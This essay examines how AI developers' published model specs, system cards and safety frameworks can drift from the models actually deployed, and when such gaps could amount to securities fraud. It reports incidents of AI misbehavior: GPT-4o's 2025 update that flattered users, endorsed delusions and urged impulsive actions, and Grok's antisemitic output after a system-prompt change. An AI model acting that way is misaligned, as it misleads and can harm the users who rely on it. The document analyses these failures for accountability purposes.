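# Keeping published AI behavior specifications true to deployed model behavior

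## What developers publish about model behavior, and how deployed models have departed from it

Companies that build large AI models publish many documents about how those models behave. Some say when a model should refuse, whose instructions it should follow when two people want different things, and how frank it should be with a user who is wrong. Others report safety tests or commit the company to certain steps before it releases a more capable model. Parents, business customers, regulators and investors rely on these documents because they have little other information. Companies change their models, often every few weeks, and do not always update the documents to match.

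The central document is the model specification, or spec, in which a developer describes how it intends its models to behave. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has published its Model Spec since 2024. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, calls its spec a constitution and published a new one on January 21, 2026. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, an essay for the research organisation GovAI, Chan counted only these two publishers in spring 2026, though another developer may have joined them since. Google DeepMind once wrote behavioral rules for a chatbot named Sparrow, but Chan found it unclear whether they still apply to the company's models. Both specs were still public late in the year. OpenAI released a rewritten version on October 29, 2026, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, and in late November Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* page still had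 almost the same preface as in January.

### The other documents

A system card is published with a model and reports test results, known limitations and safeguards. Anthropic says on its Transparency Hub, a web page about its voluntary commitments, that it issues a card or an addendum with each new model family. A card is therefore tied to a release, and several products can share it. In its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI announced the June 2025 launch of o3-pro, a version of o3 that thinks for longer, and referred readers to the o3 system card for safety details because the underlying model was the same. That reasoning is sound for the trained model but weaker for any behavior that depends on thinking time.

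Developers set out how they will assess and manage severe risks in a separate document, the safety framework. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic has two. The Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary, while the Frontier Compliance Framework of December 2025 is for complying with SB 53, a California statute on frontier AI, and with other regulation. Chan points out that such frameworks tend to concentrate on catastrophic risks. Much of a model's everyday conduct, such as flattery or how it talks to a teenager, is covered only in a spec, if at all.

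The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the company places before each conversation. It can describe intended behavior, as a spec does, but it usually also includes operational details such as the list of available tools. The model's input includes the system prompt every time it answers, but may not include the spec. Anthropic publishes system prompt updates.

Developers also describe model behavior in marketing, where claims can be hard to disprove with any test. In March 2026, for example, OpenAI told its users that GPT-5.4 Thinking "gets complex real work done accurately, effectively, and efficiently".

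### Four kinds of statement

Sorting by document only goes so far, because one page can hold sentences that go wrong in quite different ways.

Most of a spec consists of statements of intention. OpenAI (2025) writes in the Model Spec of October 27, 2025, that "we aim to maximize users' autonomy". Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that they want Claude "to be exceptionally helpful while also being honest". The many rules that begin "the assistant should" read like commands, but an outsider can learn from them only what the company wants. A statement of intention is false if the company never held the intention or has quietly given it up, but a model's misbehavior alone does not make it false.

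Statements of present fact are fewer and easier to overlook. OpenAI says the public Spec may omit details but "is fully consistent with our intended model behavior", in effect denying that it privately trains its models on contrary rules. Askell and colleagues say the constitution's "content directly shapes Claude's behavior". Someone with access to the training records could check either claim, though the answer could change within a month.

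Developers mostly publish test results outside the specs, in system cards and separate publications. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) presented test scenarios for measuring how well OpenAI's models follow the Spec. In a companion post, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI interpreted the scores as "genuine and broad improvements in model alignment over time", and added that a small part of the effect came from judging older models by newer policies. A test result describes one version of a model under one set of conditions, so when the company ships the next version, the result is still true of the old version but no longer describes the one people are using.

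Developers also make promises about their own conduct. In the October 2025 Spec, OpenAI commits to "further transparency when we further adapt model behavior in significant ways", giving system messages and local laws as examples. It also promises never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity. Anthropic promises "We will be open", for instance in system cards, about the ways Claude's behavior departs from the company's intentions, and there is some evidence that it does this. Its *Alignment* page lists a report of October 9, 2026 on unintended actions that the company had observed in evaluations and in its internal use of Claude.

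Some sentences both describe what a company does and express what it intends. "We are training our models to align to the principles" is a statement of fact about the company's activity and a statement of intention about the result. OpenAI describes the whole Spec as in many ways descriptive and also as a target, but doesn't mark which passages are which. The distinction matters in securities law, where aspirations and statements of present fact carry very different legal risks.

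### What the specs concede about themselves

"Our production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec," OpenAI (2025) wrote in the April 11, 2025 version, and it repeated the sentence in the October 2025 version. OpenAI said the same when it published a rewritten Spec in 2026, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

The concession is surely accurate but nearly useless, because readers can't learn from it which rules the models break, how badly, or whether the shortfall is growing. It applied equally in a week when ChatGPT was working more or less as OpenAI wanted and in the week when it was praising users' very bad ideas as excellent.

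OpenAI's March 2026 post is more informative. It says the Spec covers "the model, not the entire product", so memory, custom instructions, monitoring and policy enforcement all lie outside it. OpenAI usually writes the Spec to run zero to three months ahead of present model behavior. Some of the Spec's promises are also narrower than a casual reader would suppose. The commitment to transparency about system messages applies to ChatGPT and other products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers. OpenAI encourages outside developers who build on its models to honor that commitment, but does not require them to.

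Askell and colleagues warn that Claude's behavior "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". The constitution covers only Anthropic's mainline, general-access models, and they add that some models for specialized uses "don't fully fit" it. They name none of those models in the preface, so a customer of a specialized product can't tell from it how much of the constitution applies. They also expect the document to change in important ways and think parts of it are probably unclear or even contradictory.

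### The layers of a deployed system

An AI product that people use through an app or a programming interface has several components, and the company can change any one of them without changing the others. Public attention usually goes to the weights, the billions of trained numbers inside the model. Even the weights change while the model's name stays the same. The software developer and blogger Willison (2025) noted that by May 2025 the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT had gone through five major updates since its launch. The examples below come mainly from OpenAI because its release notes are unusually detailed, so the table is not evidence that OpenAI makes more changes than its competitors do.

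| Layer | What it does | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Produce the model's answers | Five major updates to GPT-4o by May 2025 |
| System prompt | Gives standing instructions ahead of each conversation | January 22, 2026: OpenAI makes GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality more conversational |
| Routing | Selects the model that answers | March 18, 2026: paying users who reach their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking now get GPT-5.4 mini |
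| Settings | Fix such things as how long the model thinks | January 10, 2026: OpenAI shortens thinking times for GPT-5.2 Thinking |
| Tools and features | Let the model search, run code, remember or edit | May 28, 2026: OpenAI removes canvas, an editing workspace, from GPT-5.5 Instant |
| Filters and monitoring | Detect harmful use and block or flag it | Anthropic regularly updates its classifiers in response to use, without listing dates on its Transparency Hub |

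OpenAI's model changes are only loosely connected to updates of its Spec. Its release notes list no Spec update between December 18, 2025 and August 18, 2026. In those eight months the company revised at least three models already in service (in February, March and May), rewrote a default personality through the system prompt, adjusted thinking times more than once and introduced several new models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. On March 11 it also retired the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT, and existing conversations with them continued automatically on newer models.

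These changes did not necessarily make the Spec inaccurate. Most concerned tone, speed or convenience, where the Spec largely sets defaults and leaves room for variation. But someone relying only on the Spec would have seen no change for eight months, and could not have told a harmless adjustment from one that broke a rule.

### Training that misses the text: GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI gives four reasons why its models fall short of its Spec. Training may lag behind changes to the Spec. It may also accidentally teach behavior that conflicts with the Spec, in which case OpenAI adjusts either the behavior or the Spec. Training doesn't cover every situation that arises in use, and models may generalize from it in unintended ways.

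All of these concern the trained model, which is consistent with the Spec's scope, but they leave out gaps that open when someone changes the system prompt or when the company drops or alters a process it had promised. A list of causes for the whole deployed system has to include those two, along with training that doesn't produce the behavior the text describes and changes to the text and the model that happen at different times.

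The best-documented failure of training began two weeks after OpenAI published the April 2025 Spec. That version told models to assume that users want to learn and to correct users' factual errors gently. In a worked example, a user insists that the Earth is flat, and the approved reply is that this contradicts the scientific consensus and that the assistant is not there to persuade. The rule was only a guideline, the weakest level of authority in the Spec, which context alone can override. In February, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* had also given the default conversational style as warm, empathetic and helpful. The model therefore had to balance warmth with correcting errors, and the text made it fairly clear how.

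On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also tried to please them by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that a main cause was giving too much weight in training to users' immediate "thumbs up" signals. People reward agreement in the moment, and training on their ratings made the model more agreeable.

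"We didn't catch this before launch," OpenAI wrote of the model's sycophancy, in a passage that the blogger lennxa reproduced in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. Users and outside experts did notice, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) described widespread reports of the chatbot endorsing outright delusions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28. Free users had the older version back by April 29, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected to finish restoring it for paying users later that day.

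OpenAI quickly reversed the update, about four days after releasing it, but many people were still exposed, since OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million a week. In the same statement, OpenAI tied the repair to its published Spec by promising more guardrails for honesty and transparency, both of which it identified as principles in the Spec.

A smaller episode followed in June 2025. OpenAI released a new version of o4-mini, a compact reasoning model, to adjust the length of its answers, and withdrew it within a week because automated monitoring detected a rise in content flags. The correction was not obviously faster than in the GPT-4o case, but this time OpenAI's own monitoring caught the problem, which produced a countable signal. A monitor that counts content flags may miss flattery, which satisfies users, at least for a while.

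### A changed system prompt: Grok, July 2025

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, made frequent antisemitic comments, which Chan attributes to an unauthorized change to its system prompt. Editing a system prompt does not change the model's weights, so testing the weights alone would not detect the edit.

According to Chan, xAI had no published spec, so there was no public statement of intended behavior to compare the comments with. The August 20, 2025 version of xAI's safety framework, published a month after the episode, still described no measures to prevent unauthorized changes to the prompt. Chan does not report how xAI discovered the change or how long the altered prompt ran, the two facts that would be most useful for judging the company's controls.

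A milder error at OpenAI involved a setting rather than a prompt. ChatGPT users can choose how long a reasoning model thinks before it answers. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI deliberately shortened two of the thinking levels for GPT-5.2 Thinking, Standard and Light, and accidentally shortened a third, Extended. Until OpenAI restored Extended on February 4, 25 days later, users who chose it got less thinking than before under the same label. OpenAI disclosed the error in its release notes but did not say how it was discovered.

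The two cases differ greatly in seriousness, but in both, a single edit made outside training reached users immediately and would not have changed the wording of any spec or system card. Chan suggests that developers describe their protections against accidental or unauthorized prompt changes, which would at least give outsiders a process to ask about.

### Text and model that change at different times: October 2025 and October 2026

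The rewritten Spec of October 29, 2026 is a clear example of the text changing before the deployed models did. OpenAI regrouped its guidance under five values, Newsroom America reported: the model should be faithful to what people intend, keep harm to a minimum, be honest and open, strengthen people's ability to decide for themselves, and act with care. OpenAI also retired most of its detailed guidance on style. The company disclosed the gap between the text and its models when it published the new Spec. It said it was exploring new training methods to teach the values and would share results in later updates, but gave no date. If the usual lead of up to three months holds, most of the new text should describe deployed models by the end of January 2027.

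The gap between OpenAI's current Model Spec and models trained on the previous version may not matter much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them philosophically and practically similar, with the red lines on severe harms unchanged. One change could still matter. The rule that a model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions was root-level, so no user or developer could override it, but it is now user-level, so an explicit instruction can set it aside. Mowshowitz regretted the demotion, but relayed an AI model's assessment that it changes nothing in practice, given what users could already do. If it does change anything, a model trained on the older text would be stricter than the current Spec allows and would refuse developers who relied on the new wording.

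Publishing a new spec does not by itself change a model already in service. Under the April 2025 Spec, a model was to follow the version it had been trained on and ignore later ones, unless OpenAI instructed otherwise at the highest level of authority. This rule has a good engineering rationale, since a model that acted on any document labeled as the new Spec would be easy to manipulate. But it also means a company can publish a new spec without changing its model's behavior, or change the behavior without publishing a new spec. Chan raises the less innocent possibility that a developer might respond to public criticism by editing the spec without changing the model.

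Deployed behavior can also change before the published specification does. On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant to better recognize and respond to people in distress, and began routing sensitive conversations to it. OpenAI did not publish a Spec that extended the self-harm section to signs of delusion and mania until October 27, 24 days later. The earlier Spec already covered self-harm, so it was incomplete rather than wrong, and the delay seems unlikely to have harmed anyone. But a reader who checked it in mid-October to learn how ChatGPT treats a delusional user would not have found what OpenAI had just trained the model to do.

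The Spec can also retain guidance that models no longer need. It once advised models to show their work before answering problems that require calculation. By March 2026 OpenAI was explaining that its newer models learn to do this in training without the advice, and in August 2026 it removed what it called outdated guidance for models that predate reasoning. Such a leftover instruction is harmless, but it is a sign that nobody had been checking each line against the models as they changed.

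### A changed promise: the Responsible Scaling Policy, February 2026

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Under the policy, the company tests whether a model has reached a threshold of dangerous capability, such as being able to help make chemical or biological weapons. If it has, the policy requires stronger security and tighter safeguards on the model's use. These commitments cover the company's procedures, so the model's behavior cannot fulfill or break them.

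Anthropic revised the policy in February 2026 and explained the revision in one sentence on its Transparency Hub, as an update to reflect the company's "current understanding of AI and mitigating catastrophic risk". The entry does not list any commitment that Anthropic removed or weakened, so readers can tell from it that the promise has changed but not which parts of the earlier one are gone.

Anthropic made this change on purpose and disclosed it, so unlike in a case like GPT-4o, there was no fault to detect and nothing to roll back. It had also always presented the policy as one that would evolve. The people at risk are those who based a decision on the 2023 text and did not check it again. They can protect themselves by comparing the two versions line by line. Mowshowitz had such a comparison made for OpenAI's Spec and could also consult the company's changelog, but still needed a long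 article to work out which edits mattered.

Anthropic has also made process commitments that outsiders can track more easily. It says it publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, describing the dangers of its systems and its decisions about whether to continue developing and deploying them. It also says it shares the reports with its board and has independent outside parties review them. Outsiders can check whether the reports appear on schedule, but it is harder to check whether a report describes the models in use at the time, because a company that updates its models as often as OpenAI's 2026 release notes show could revise several between reports.

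## When a gap between statement and fact is securities fraud

No American securities rule mentions model specs, so anyone who wants to sue over one under securities law has to use the general ban on deceiving people who buy or sell securities, mainly Rule 10b-5. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued this rule under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. It forbids "any untrue statement of a material fact". It also forbids omitting a material fact if the omission makes the company's other statements misleading. The rule applies wherever the statement appears, including web pages and interviews as well as annual reports.

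### The elements of a claim

An investor suit under Rule 10b-5 fails if any element is missing. The Supreme Court listed the elements in *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011). In March 2025, a federal judge in Michigan considered most of them in a case about self-driving cars, *In re General Motors Company Securities Litigation*. FindLaw publishes the full opinion.

Investors must identify a statement that was false or misleading when the company made it. A statement that becomes untrue later raises the separate duties to correct and update. Judges read the words in context, as a reasonable investor would. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, the complaint must specify each statement and explain why it was misleading. A complaint that OpenAI's models often depart from its Model Spec would fail unless it quoted a sentence and gave facts that contradict it.

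The misstated fact must also be material. Under *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably have viewed it as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information. Much of a spec would fail this test, since few investors would pay less for a developer's shares because its chatbot uses more bullet points than the spec allows. But a rule about whether the model deletes files without asking could be material if large customers choose the product because of it.

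Scienter, meaning intent to deceive or recklessness, is often the hardest element to prove. The federal appeals court that covers Michigan describes recklessness as "akin to conscious disregard". Under *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), the investors' complaint must support an inference of scienter at least as compelling as any innocent explanation. For example, if OpenAI did miss GPT-4o's flattery before release, investors could hardly have shown scienter over a sentence in the April 2025 Spec, however badly the model violated it. They would have had a better case if OpenAI had repeated the sentence after reading users' complaints about the flattery.

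The statement must also be connected with the purchase or sale of a security, but it doesn't have to mention shares or address shareholders. In the Michigan case, a General Motors subsidiary had told reporters about one road accident. The judge found a sufficient link to trading in GM's stock because widely read outlets carried the story and analysts would have considered it in valuing GM.

Reliance would be almost impossible to prove for thousands of shareholders one by one, and very few of them will have read a model spec. Under *Basic*, courts instead presume that anyone who bought shares at the market price in an efficient market relied on public statements, because the price reflects them.

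Finally, investors must show that they lost money and that the falsehood caused the loss. They usually do this by pointing to a corrective disclosure, an event that revealed the truth and was followed by a fall in the share price. The disclosure can come from a whistleblower or a newspaper, but the information has to be new to the market. This could be a problem for claims about chatbots, because users post screenshots of a misbehaving model within hours, and traders may learn little from the company's later admission.

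### Suits by the SEC and suits over private companies

The SEC does not have to prove reliance or loss under Rule 10b-5. Investors must show harm because they sue for compensation, but the SEC enforces the rule on the public's behalf and can act before anyone has lost money. It must still prove a material misstatement, scienter and a connection with a securities transaction. It can sometimes avoid having to prove scienter by suing under Section 17(a) of the Securities Act of 1933, which covers the offer and sale of securities. The Supreme Court held in *Aaron v. SEC* (1980) that negligence is enough for two of that section's three parts.

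The ban also covers companies whose shares have never traded on an exchange. Section 10(b) of the 1934 Act applies to "any security", registered or not, and a startup that sells shares to a venture fund is selling securities. *The First Real Test* (2026), a survey of technology fraud cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, gives several examples. The SEC accused the blood-testing company Theranos of raising more than $700 million through false claims about its analyzer. It accused the former chief executive of Stimwave, a medical-device startup, of defrauding investors of about $41 million with a nerve stimulator that included a non-functioning piece of plastic.

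An investor who sues a private company has to show actual reliance on the statement, because there is no presumption of reliance without an efficient market. A fund could probably show this if it studied the developer's safety claims before a funding round, but not if it never opened the spec. Even then, the SEC could bring a case over the same statement.

### Aspirations, opinions and silence

Most disputes over sentences like those in a spec are about whether the sentence asserts anything that could be false. In *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), a pension fund sued the computer maker HP after its chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned over inaccurate expense reports and an undisclosed relationship with a contractor. HP had published a code of ethics, and Hurd had publicly championed it. The federal appeals court for the western states held that the code was inherently aspirational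 because it set out what HP wanted of its staff and did not assert that everyone complied. The court also reasoned that a contrary ruling would be unworkable, because SEC rules push companies to publish such codes and a company would risk a fraud suit each time an employee broke one.

The appeals court in New York took a similar view of statements about legal compliance in *Singh v. Cigna* (2019). Cigna, a health insurer, had told investors that it had established policies and procedures to comply with the rules of Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans. In January 2016 the government barred it from enrolling new customers in some Medicare plans because of serious violations. The court found Cigna's statements too generic for an investor to rely on and regarded the suit as an attempt to recast mismanagement as fraud.

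The same court had ruled the other way in *Meyer v. Jinkosolar* (2014), where the company had given more detail. Jinkosolar, a Chinese solar panel maker, had described its pollution-control equipment and 24-hour monitoring teams. Investors alleged that it knew at the time that the equipment was failing to prevent serious pollution. Calling a document a "code of conduct" does not always protect a company either. In 2018 a federal judge in New York let investors sue the jewelry chain Signet over a statement in its code that it made employment decisions on merit. They alleged that managers made women's careers depend on accepting sexual demands, which would directly contradict the code.

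A model spec resembles HP's code in most ways. It mostly describes what the assistant should do, and both OpenAI and Anthropic warn that their models fall short. But a developer trains its model and can measure the result, which HP couldn't do with its chief executive, so a reader might reasonably take "the assistant should never do this" as closer to a product description than to a moral exhortation. A court could accept that argument for a specific, absolute rule, but probably not for a whole document presented as a target.

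Courts judge opinions under a separate test, from *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, had told buyers of its shares that it believed its contracts with drug makers were lawful. The government later sued, alleging kickbacks. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. An opinion can still create liability if the speaker doesn't hold it, if it contains a false fact, or if the speaker omits facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. For example, a company may mislead investors if it says it believes its conduct is lawful but doesn't disclose that it never consulted a lawyer. *Omnicare* concerned a separate provision on share offerings, but appeals courts have applied its reasoning to Rule 10b-5.

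Under that test, a developer that writes "we believe this is our best-aligned model yet" implies that somebody checked, but doesn't guarantee that the claim is true. OpenAI interpreted its own Model Spec test scores favorably, and that interpretation would have been easier to attack if the company had not disclosed that it judged older models by newer policies.

The part of Rule 10b-5 that deals with statements prohibits half-truths but not silence. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), investors complained that a company that stored heavy fuel oil had said nothing about a coming international limit on the sulfur content of ships' fuel. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a pure omission is not actionable under that part of the rule, even if another regulation required the disclosure. The Court illustrated the difference with a child who has eaten a whole cake. Saying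 nothing to his parents is a pure omission, while telling them he had dessert is a half-truth.

A developer that publishes a spec and never reports how well its models follow it is therefore mostly safe under Rule 10b-5. Investors would have to argue that the spec implies the models follow it well, so publishing it without the bad results is a half-truth. OpenAI's general admission that its models fall short of the Spec makes that argument much harder.

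A warning can mislead if it presents something that has already happened as a mere possibility. Anthropic's warning that Claude "might not always" live up to the constitution is worded as a possibility in this way. In *Smith v. The Gap* (May 2026), summarized in Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026), the New York appeals court refused to treat every such warning as fraud. Clothing retailers constantly misjudge demand, so no reasonable investor would read Gap's warning about that risk as a denial that it was happening. The court distinguished such "ubiquitous risks" from more discrete or event-driven ones. It is widely known that language models make mistakes, so a general warning is probably safe. But a developer would have much less protection if it warned that an update might someday make its model encourage delusions while its staff were already dealing with that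 problem.

### SolarWinds and the page written for customers

The closest analogue to a published spec in these cases is a SolarWinds web page about passwords. SolarWinds sells software for monitoring computer networks, and nearly all of the 500 largest American companies used its main product, Orion. In 2020 SolarWinds discovered that attackers, widely believed to work for Russian intelligence, had put malicious code into an Orion update. The SEC sued the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown, in October 2023.

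SolarWinds said in a "Security Statement" on its website that its practices "enforce the use of complex passwords", according to Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from the Motion to Dismiss Ruling in SEC v. SolarWinds*. The SEC alleged that one product's default password was "password" and that the password to one of the company's servers was "solarwinds123". It also alleged that SolarWinds freely gave employees administrative rights they did not need for their jobs, despite its claims about access controls in the statement.

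On July 18, 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer allowed the fraud claims over the Security Statement to proceed. SolarWinds had argued that it wrote the page for customers, but anyone could read it, including investors. On scienter, the judge cited Brown's internal presentations about the company's security weaknesses. He dismissed most of the other claims, including one about disclosure controls. He considered a 2020 blog post puffery because Brown wrote in it only that SolarWinds "places a premium on the security of its products", which nobody can test. Brown had promoted the Security Statement too, but it described practices that somebody could check.

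The SEC never proved its allegations. *SolarWinds Dismissed*, by Tannenbaum and Rudawski, recounts that after the two sides exchanged evidence, the SEC acknowledged in a joint statement of facts that SolarWinds did implement practices described on the page, including enforcing password complexity and assigning access by role. The parties announced a settlement in principle in July 2025 but did not complete it. The SEC dropped the case for good on November 20, 2025. Its notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), described the decision as an exercise of the agency's discretion.

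The 2024 ruling still stands as one trial judge's view that such a page can support a fraud claim, but other judges don't have to follow it. The SEC's later acknowledgment points to a problem that would also arise with a spec. A company can enforce a password policy on most machines and still leave a server with a terrible password, so "we enforce complex passwords" can be true of the program as a whole but not of that server. Jenner & Block read the ruling as covering companies that know they are not following a practice as described, or are falling short of it by a "wide margin". On that reading, occasional lapses would not make a general claim of adherence fraudulent.

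### Cruise and the meaning of "driverless"

The Michigan case shows how much can depend on the words a company uses to describe a machine's behavior. General Motors owned most of Cruise, a robotaxi company worth about $30 billion in early 2021. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit the pedestrian, stopped, then drove about 20 feet with the pedestrian underneath. California suspended Cruise's permits, and Cruise recalled its whole fleet. As the news emerged, GM's shares fell three times, by roughly 2 to 5 percent each time, and investors sued.

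On March 28, 2025, Judge Shalina Kumar went through the statements in groups, taking the investors' allegations as true, as judges must at this stage.

| Statement about Cruise's cars | Contrary facts that the investors alleged | Ruling in March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| They operate with "the human out of the loop" | Remote staff helped to operate the cars | Plausibly false, but no scienter: dismissed |
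| They are "fully driverless" | Staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles | Not false in context: dismissed |
| They have "Level 4" autonomy | Cars stalled in traffic, and staff directed them remotely 2–4% of the time | Survived against Cruise and two executives |
| They are "safer than a human driver" | Cars drove erratically and crashed | No data on human drivers: dismissed |
| They need "basically zero incremental work to get to revenue" | Cars could not run without frequent human help | Survived, because the defendants objected too late |
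| The car in the October accident stopped on impact | It then dragged the pedestrian | Survived against Cruise and its chief executive |

The fraud claim over "fully driverless", which seems the boldest statement in the table, failed because GM and Cruise had explained the term. They had said repeatedly that it meant a car with no safety driver inside, and Cruise's safety report and the press had both described the remote staff. A company's own definitions can protect it if it publishes them and uses them consistently.

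"Level 4" is a technical term defined in an engineering society's scale of vehicle automation. A Level 4 system must carry out the entire driving task in the conditions it was designed for, and must bring the car to a safe stop when it can't continue. Because the definition covers the "entire" task, remote help for even 2–4% of the time was enough to contradict the claim. Law360's *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (2026) concluded that technical jargon can be used against the company that uses it. AI developers have no equivalent outside standard for words such as "aligned", but a developer that publishes a detailed test and reports that its model passed has, in effect, set its own standard.

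The investors' challenge to Cruise's safety comparison failed because they had plenty of evidence that its cars drove badly but none that people drive better. This matters for AI developers too, because they often announce that a new model is safer than the last. Someone challenging a claim like "our most honest model so far" would need figures for both models, and usually only the developer has them.

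The ruling on scienter depended on who received which reports. Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, chaired Cruise's board, received quarterly reports and spoke weekly with Cruise's then chief executive, Dan Ammann, but the judge found no strong inference that she knew the facts that would rule out Level 4. Kyle Vogt, who succeeded Ammann, received monthly figures on how often remote staff intervened and, according to one former employee, a call about broken-down cars "almost every night". The "Level 4" claims therefore survived against Vogt and Cruise's chief operating officer, who got similar reports. For a model spec, the equivalent evidence would be internal test results and a record of who had read them.

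In February 2026 the judge reconsidered and dismissed all remaining claims against GM and its officers, because the investors had agreed to hold each defendant liable only for its own statements. The source for this is *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action* (2026), an announcement by GM's lawyers at Paul, Weiss. Cruise and its former executives remained as defendants. In late May 2026 the investors asked the court to certify the case as a class action, according to Law360's case page.

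### Nate and the hidden call center

Albert Saniger raised more than $40 million for Nate, the shopping app startup he founded. According to the government's allegations, as described by Quinn Emanuel, he told investors that the app used its own AI to complete online purchases "without human intervention" and succeeded 93 to 97 percent of the time. The government alleges that the true automation rate was "effectively zero" and that contractors in a call center in the Philippines, and later in Romania, placed the orders by hand. Saniger also allegedly restricted access to a dashboard showing the automation rate and had staff prioritize investors' orders so that those purchases would go smoothly.

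After a June 2022 news article questioned the company's use of AI, Saniger allegedly scaled back his claims and said that people handled only a few tasks, such as payment risks and unusual purchases. If the allegations are true, this account was a half-truth at best, because it disclosed that people were involved but concealed that they did nearly everything.

In April 2025 the SEC sued Saniger for fraud, and federal prosecutors in New York charged Saniger with one count each of securities fraud and wire fraud. Saniger pleaded not guilty. As of June 2026 both cases were at an early stage, with pretrial motions in the criminal case due in September and a conference set for November 5. Quinn Emanuel describes the matter as the first about AI disclosures to proceed toward trial rather than a settlement, so a jury could test such claims for the first time.

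The elements of securities fraud are unusually easy to match to the allegations against Saniger. He spoke directly to people deciding whether to buy shares, gave a number, and allegedly hid the evidence against it. A dispute over a spec would rarely be so simple, because the developer would have written the text for users, the model would follow most of it, and the executives might sincerely believe that it followed nearly all of it.

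### How often investors sue over AI

Investors have brought more of these suits since 2024, but few concern the sort of behavior that a spec describes. Cornerstone Research, a consulting firm that compiles its counts with Stanford Law School, recorded the following numbers of AI-related class actions in federal courts:

| 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
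| 5 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

Of the 15 suits in the first half of 2026, seven concerned the development of AI products and five involved data centers. The 15 made up 13% of the main category of securities class actions but 73%, or $385 billion, of the fall in market value that Cornerstone associates with all such suits. That figure measures the whole drop in the companies' value around the end of the period in dispute, whatever caused it, and a few very large companies can dominate it, so it is little evidence of the suits' merits.

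Shah, Riper and Nasta, in *Trends in AI-Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025*, used a narrower definition than Cornerstone and found 51 cases from 2020 through 2025, compared with Cornerstone's 57. In 33 of them, investors alleged "AI washing", meaning the company exaggerated its AI or how much it contributed to the business. In 18, they alleged that the company hid risks or limitations. Only six cases involved an algorithm that failed to work as the company had led investors to expect, which is the closest category to a model that violates its specification. One of those six concerned a weapons scanner that missed certain weapons.

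These suits have not been especially successful. Shah and colleagues cite an analysis of nine rulings on motions to dismiss or similar requests between 2023 and mid-2025, which found that defendants defeated at least some claims in every case. Eight cases had settled by January 30, 2026, for a median of about $4 million, compared with nearly $13 million for securities class actions generally. One of the eight settled for $189 million, and eight cases are too few to establish a pattern.

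Securities class actions rarely go to trial. Three reached a jury verdict in the first half of 2026, and the only defendant to lose was Elon Musk, over statements about the number of bots and fake accounts on Twitter. Like the dispute over "Level 4", that case concerned a technical matter that somebody could count.

### Four sentences tested

Suppose a developer publishes a spec and a page about its models, and four sentences from them end up in a lawsuit. The developer's own tests show that the deployed model agrees with users' factual errors in a third of the conversations that contain them. Senior executives have seen the results.

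| Sentence | What would make it false | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| "We want our assistant to tell users the truth, even when it is unwelcome." | The company did not want this: executives had secretly told staff to reward flattery | The test results alone |
| "We train our models to follow this document." | Staff had left the document out of the current model's training | The model often ignores its training |
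| "Our current model followed this document in 92 percent of test conversations." | The real figure was 67 percent, or came from another model | A failure among the other 8 percent |
| "Outside experts will test every new model before we release it." | The company had no plan to arrange the tests when it wrote this | It later skipped a test for lack of time |

The statement of intention is the hardest to challenge, because bad test results don't show that the company never had the aim. A judge following *Hewlett-Packard* or *Cigna* would probably dismiss the claim without examining the model, either because the statement asserts nothing that evidence could contradict or because it is too general to matter to an investor. A secret order to reward flattery would change the case by proving that the stated intention was false and that the executives knew it. But few outsiders could obtain such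 an order before suing, and investors normally cannot demand internal documents until their complaint survives a motion to dismiss.

"We train our models to follow this document" is a statement of present fact that training records could disprove. But it would still be literally true if the company used the document for a small part of training and rewarded the model far more heavily for pleasing users. Investors would then have to argue that the sentence is a half-truth because a reasonable reader would expect the document to have a real influence on the result. To show scienter, they would also need to connect the people who wrote or approved the sentence with the people who knew how training worked, as investors managed to do for Vogt but not for Barra.

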